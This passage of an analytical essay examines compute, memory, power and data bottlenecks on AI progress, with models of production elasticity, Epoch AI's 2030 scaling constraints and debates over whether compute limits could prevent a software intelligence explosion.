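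The opposing view is that logic chips are a more fundamental problem than HBM. Huawei can't use TSMC's factories and depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. As a result, Huawei's chips are slower than NVIDIA's and cost more to make. More HBM would let Huawei finish more chips but would not make each one faster at arithmetic.

Both views can be right at different times. Production of logic chips could well have been the limit while the stockpile lasted, with memory becoming the limit as the stockpile ran down. The evidence favours memory as the immediate limit on the number of chips in late 2026, but it comes largely from unnamed sources, and nobody has published figures for China's unused stocks of logic chips. If CXMT's yield improved sharply, logic could become the limit again within a year or two.

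### Slower spread, slower frontier or both?

AI companies can shift memory from phones to AI by paying more, as IDC's estimate of committed capacity shows. But when rich AI companies bid against one another, they only change who gets the available HBM. Some of SK Hynix's customers switched to shorter stacks, which suggests that even large buyers were not getting all they wanted.

A company that develops and sells AI can choose which activities to cut when it gets fewer chips than expected. Suppose it planned to use 60,000 chips for customers and 40,000 for research, but received only 90,000. If it still uses 40,000 for research on its next model, it has 50,000 left for customers, a sixth fewer than planned.

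Shorter stacks also tend to favour training. An AI chip with eight 12-layer stacks might have 288 GB of HBM, and one with eight 8-layer stacks 192 GB. The same number of memory layers can supply 1.5 times as many 192 GB chips, if the designer can get the logic dies. Work limited by arithmetic, such as most early training, could then run up to 50% faster. For the 70-billion-weight model with texts of 8,000 tokens, each 192 GB chip has room for 93 texts instead of 166, and total output rises by only about 26%. The advantage for training shrinks when developers teach models to reason, because that involves generating a lot of text.

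In the United States, scarce memory has therefore probably slowed the spread of AI more than progress on the most advanced models. Chinese developers are less protected from the shortage, because they can't legally buy HBM without a licence, even if they offer more money. If they can't rent enough foreign chips, a memory shortage can slow progress on their best models as well as the spread of their services.

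## How do mismatches change forecasts of AI progress?

A slow-growing input can lower a ten-year forecast a hundredfold or more if it is hard to replace, but it has a much smaller effect if other inputs can replace it. Forecasters therefore need to know the elasticity of substitution as well as the growth rates, but nobody has measured it well for AI.

### One formula, very different forecasts

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity production function:

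output = (*a* × *X*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *Y*^*ρ*)^(1 ÷ *ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

*X* and *Y* are the amounts of the two inputs compared with today, *a* is the weight of the first, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other, buyers use about 5% more of it relative to the other.

As *σ* approaches 0, the formula turns into the smallest-input model. When *σ* is 0.5, it has the same form as Amdahl's law. As *σ* approaches 1, it becomes *X*^*a* × *Y*^(1 − *a*), and more of either input always helps.

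Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year and a second input grows 1.3-fold. If they start in balance and have equal weights, output grows by these factors:

| Elasticity | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 28 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 363 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2,600 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output cannot exceed twice the scarce input, so output growth eventually slows to 1.3-fold a year, compared with a steady 1.8-fold if the elasticity is 1. An error in the elasticity therefore affects a ten-year forecast far more than a three-year one.

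The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adapt. The operator of a finished data centre can do little about a lack of memory, but within a year or two developers can design models that need less of it.

### Four limits on training in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. The largest runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so six more years of growth would lead to

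5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ = 2 × 10²⁹ operations

Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

It concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ was probably feasible and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

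The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts (GW)

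It projected that American AI data centres would have 30 GW in 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023, and that one company could devote about 8 GW to a single training run if it used 80% of its capacity for training. Epoch AI later estimated that AI's power demand was split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users. If the company used one-third of its capacity for training instead, the largest run would get about 3 GW.

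Demand for power also seems to be growing faster than the 47% a year in that projection. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. If chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, the rate in the 2024 analysis, their power demand doubles every year. American AI data centres would then go from 5 GW, Epoch AI's later baseline, to 30 GW in about two and a half years. The efficiency of newer chips may be improving faster than the 2024 rate, but power looks like a more pressing limit than it did in 2024.

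Money alone can't quickly remove the limit set by power supply. Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas power plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030. The share rises because compute per dollar doubles every two years, while energy efficiency takes three years to double. Developers could afford the extra cost, but a new transmission line takes about ten years and a connection to the American grid about five.

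Local opposition causes further delays. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in three years. These cancellations are a small part of the industry's investment.

Epoch AI correctly named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limits on chip production. It expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30–100% a year, and new chips to get 44% faster each year. Combined, these rates would increase compute 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, a range that includes the recent growth of 2.6-fold a year.

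Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of them. Llama 3.1 used at most about 1% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024, and Epoch AI thought the largest run could use 26%. Once runs reach their maximum share, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

The estimate for data had the widest range, mainly because it is unknown how many text tokens an image should count as. Epoch AI's central guess was 22 tokens for an image or a second of video, with a range of 2 to 290. *X-Foresight* turned a second of driving into about 2,000 tokens per camera, so the amount of available data depends heavily on how developers encode it.

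In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still expect internet data to grow too slowly to sustain the current pace past 2028. They also note that recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on models that learn from their own attempts once those attempts have been checked.

Epoch AI estimated what such data might cost. Suppose a model with *N* weights, trained on *D* tokens, writes the training data for a model that uses ten times as much compute. The new model needs √10 times as many weights and tokens. If careful step-by-step writing makes each token ten times as expensive to generate, then

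generating the data: 2 × *N* × √10 *D* × 10 = 63 *ND*

training the new model: 6 × √10 *N* × √10 *D* = 60 *ND*

Generating data would therefore roughly double the compute needed. The extra compute would make up for a shortage of data only if the generated text were as useful as human text.

Latency limits training because each batch of text must be finished before the next one starts, and larger models have more layers to compute in sequence. A model with 700 trillion weights would need about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Training could finish in nine months only if each batch took 0.1 seconds or less.

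Epoch AI assumed servers of eight chips and suggested that larger ones would ease this limit. NVIDIA's 72-chip cabinets are such servers, so the limit is probably further away now.

### Training runs smaller than the trend

At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by late 2026. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Other companies may have trained larger models, but a developer didn't need to stay on the trend to compete.

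In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports a similar statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

Independent estimates make this plausible. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would match the capability of a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations using mid-2024 methods, five times what the fourfold trend alone would have given.

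Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can be this important even if training runs are small, because developers use much more of it to find better algorithms than to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

Better algorithms can also depend on better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". This data progress includes better filtering of web text and new material for the later stages of training. If he is right, some of the algorithmic progress that seems to substitute for data comes from improved data.

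### Would compute hold back AI that does AI research?

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. If they replaced human researchers, better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these could then find still better algorithms. Whether this process could speed up without limit depends on how much the research also relies on experiments, which use compute.

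Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the process as

rate of improvement = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*(compute, labour)^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *F* is the constant-elasticity function. The exponent *φ* measures how past progress affects the next advance, *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *θ* is a constant. If compute stays fixed and the elasticity is above 1, progress can explode when *φ* + *λ* is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, *F* has an upper limit, and an explosion requires *φ* alone to be above 1. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

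Some economists expect a ceiling because every project has tasks that machines can't yet do. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution well below 1, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people still did the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to tenfold.

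Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures for the US economy. If automation with AI follows past patterns, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

These figures are preliminary, and the history behind them relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks companies automated and when. They also describe a whole economy, much of which is harder to automate than software research.

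The same history shows that weak links change over time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had never taken on new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this process in a model of AI research, where the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. The model omits limits on compute for training and experiments.

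### What the laboratories' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, then

ln(compute per employee) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. The elasticity estimated from the data was 2.58, so compute and researchers appeared to be good substitutes.

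In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so experiments become more expensive as those runs grow. The estimate then fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under this assumption, adding researchers without adding compute would achieve almost nothing.

The data can't show which version is right. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute, whereas the later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that it was nine times training compute. An error in this ratio would not affect the first result if the error were constant. But the assumption means that every laboratory could run the same number of frontier-sized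 experiments every year, so the second result partly reflects the assumption.

### Can better algorithms get around scarce compute?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit early on. It starts by calculating how fast research could go with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute. With equal weights,

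top speed compared with today = 2^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

| Elasticity | Top speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Estimates of around 0.7 for American manufacturing would limit the speedup to five or six times. Forethought considers a limit below ten times implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

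Forethought argues that algorithmic progress does not depend only on experiments near the size of the largest models, as a sceptic might claim. It says that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet progress did not slow. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments does not strictly limit progress. It is weaker evidence about progress under fixed compute, since total compute was growing rapidly throughout.

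The formula may be unreliable over such large changes. A comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the Alignment Forum version, describes a hypothetical AI company whose only computer is a person with an abacus. With a low elasticity, the formula implies that modern chips would speed up its research only about fourfold. Economists have estimated the elasticity from much smaller changes in labour and capital.

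Other evidence suggests that algorithms and compute need each other. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale and finds that some improvements don't help small models at all. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

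If compute stops growing, better algorithms help only until they catch up with the available compute. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected compute to grow, and might have found different methods if compute had stayed scarce.

Although export controls limited its hardware, DeepSeek completed the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in only 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, which would cost less than $6 million at $2 an hour. That doesn't include the experiments before the final run, so DeepSeek-V3 shows that better methods can save training compute, but not that they can replace experiments.

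Forethought roughly estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. The range is wide because a small change in the elasticity greatly changes the top speed.

Real-world data could limit progress more than compute does in some fields. An AI system can change a training program and measure the result on a computer, but a biologist still has to wait for an experiment. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the data constraint to vary widely between fields. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI progress could speed up in programming and mathematics well before it does in work that is harder to test.

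### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without growth in human labour or compute. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. Each new index point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

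They put the actual gain at about 9%. Claude models rose 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as productively with AI:

4^(1 ÷ 16) = 1.09

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The threshold may be too high as well. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, as *Rosetta Stone* estimates, the return to research rises to 1.63 and the threshold falls to about 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. The estimate therefore doesn't rule out that AI is already close to self-sustaining acceleration.

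It is also hard to separate AI's contribution from that of extra compute. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, on the grounds that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula with an elasticity of 1:

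software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this formula, quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling compute as well makes it four times as fast. If the formula is roughly right, a compute shortage would slow AI-driven research considerably but not stop it.

### Two earlier forecasts of a bottleneck

Wulf and McKee expected the memory wall to hold back ordinary programs within about a decade of 1994. Their figure of 98.8 cycles per memory access in 2010 implies that a processor would wait almost 9,800 cycles for DRAM. A typical processor in 2010 ran at about 3 billion cycles a second and waited some 60 nanoseconds, or 180 cycles. Even if 1% of requests had still gone to DRAM, the average would have been

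0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 180 = 2.8 cycles

This is below the five cycles at which they had placed the wall. The predicted date was wrong mainly because processors stopped getting 80% faster each year. After the mid-2000s, heat prevented manufacturers from raising clock speeds much further, so they put several cores on each chip instead. Better caches, which TU Wien emphasises, also helped.

The underlying mismatch persisted. Shalf (2007), in *About Memory Bandwidth*, pointed out that multicore chips were still doubling their arithmetic capacity every 18 months, so they needed ever more data. Engineers had been working around the problem for years. Kruger (2008) quotes the processor designer Richard Sites, who wrote in 1996 that "the real design action is in the memory subsystems". Memory bandwidth later severely limited language models that generate text, which Wulf and McKee could not have foreseen.

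In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that high costs, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon slow the growth in compute used to train the largest models. It thought the slowdown might already have begun. Training compute had grown 600,000-fold between a notable model from 2012 and one from 2020, or about 5.3-fold a year.

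Training compute instead kept growing four- to fivefold a year until at least 2024, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. To overcome the real obstacles, developers increased spending on training runs about 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers expanded production, and engineers learned to train one model on 16,000 chips.

CSET was more accurate about what developers would do once compute became expensive. It expected them to rely more on better algorithms and hardware, and Anthropic's smaller training runs fit that prediction. But it doubted that these improvements could fully make up for slower growth in compute, and Anthropic's models kept advancing quickly even though their training runs used far less compute than the old trend projected.

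Optimistic forecasts can fail for similar reasons. Kryder's projection for disks and the Decadal Plan's projection for sensors both extrapolated past growth too far. These few cases can't show how often bottleneck forecasts fail, because people remember striking mistakes better than modest forecasts that came true.

### A date, a cost or a change of slope

Forecasting a date makes sense when a known stock is running out and little can replace it. Even then, the forecast should be a range, because both the stock and the rate of use can change. For example, Epoch AI's forecast of when human-written text would run out moved from 2026 to 2028.

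A shortage that people can overcome with money is better treated as a cost, or as a fixed delay. Suppose one leaves the industry with half the compute it would otherwise have had, after which compute grows 2.5-fold a year as before. The delay is

ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.76 years

The industry reaches every later level of compute about nine months late, but the delay doesn't grow. The 2024 packaging shortage caused this kind of delay.

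If the shortage lowers the growth rate itself, the delay keeps growing. With an elasticity of 1, equal weights and a second input that grows 1.3-fold a year, suppose growth in compute falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold:

| Growth in compute | Time to tenfold output | Time to hundredfold output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| Delay | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |

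*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task that AI can complete as a result of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that algorithmic progress also depends on investment in compute. In the model, slower growth in compute therefore slows algorithmic progress too. The model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so it isn't evidence about whether one is possible.

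Memory now adds to the cost of AI progress, but within a few years it could slow the rate of progress. AI companies have obtained more memory partly by taking a larger share of what factories make. IDC counts half of DRAM and flash capacity as tied up. If all of that half goes to AI and AI's needs double every year, AI would need the full capacity in one year. If AI uses only a quarter so far, it would take two years.

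After that, the supply of memory for AI could grow only as fast as total memory production, which Micron forecasts will grow a little over 20% a year. Faster growth in AI would have to come from models that need less memory, or from more factories than manufacturers now plan.
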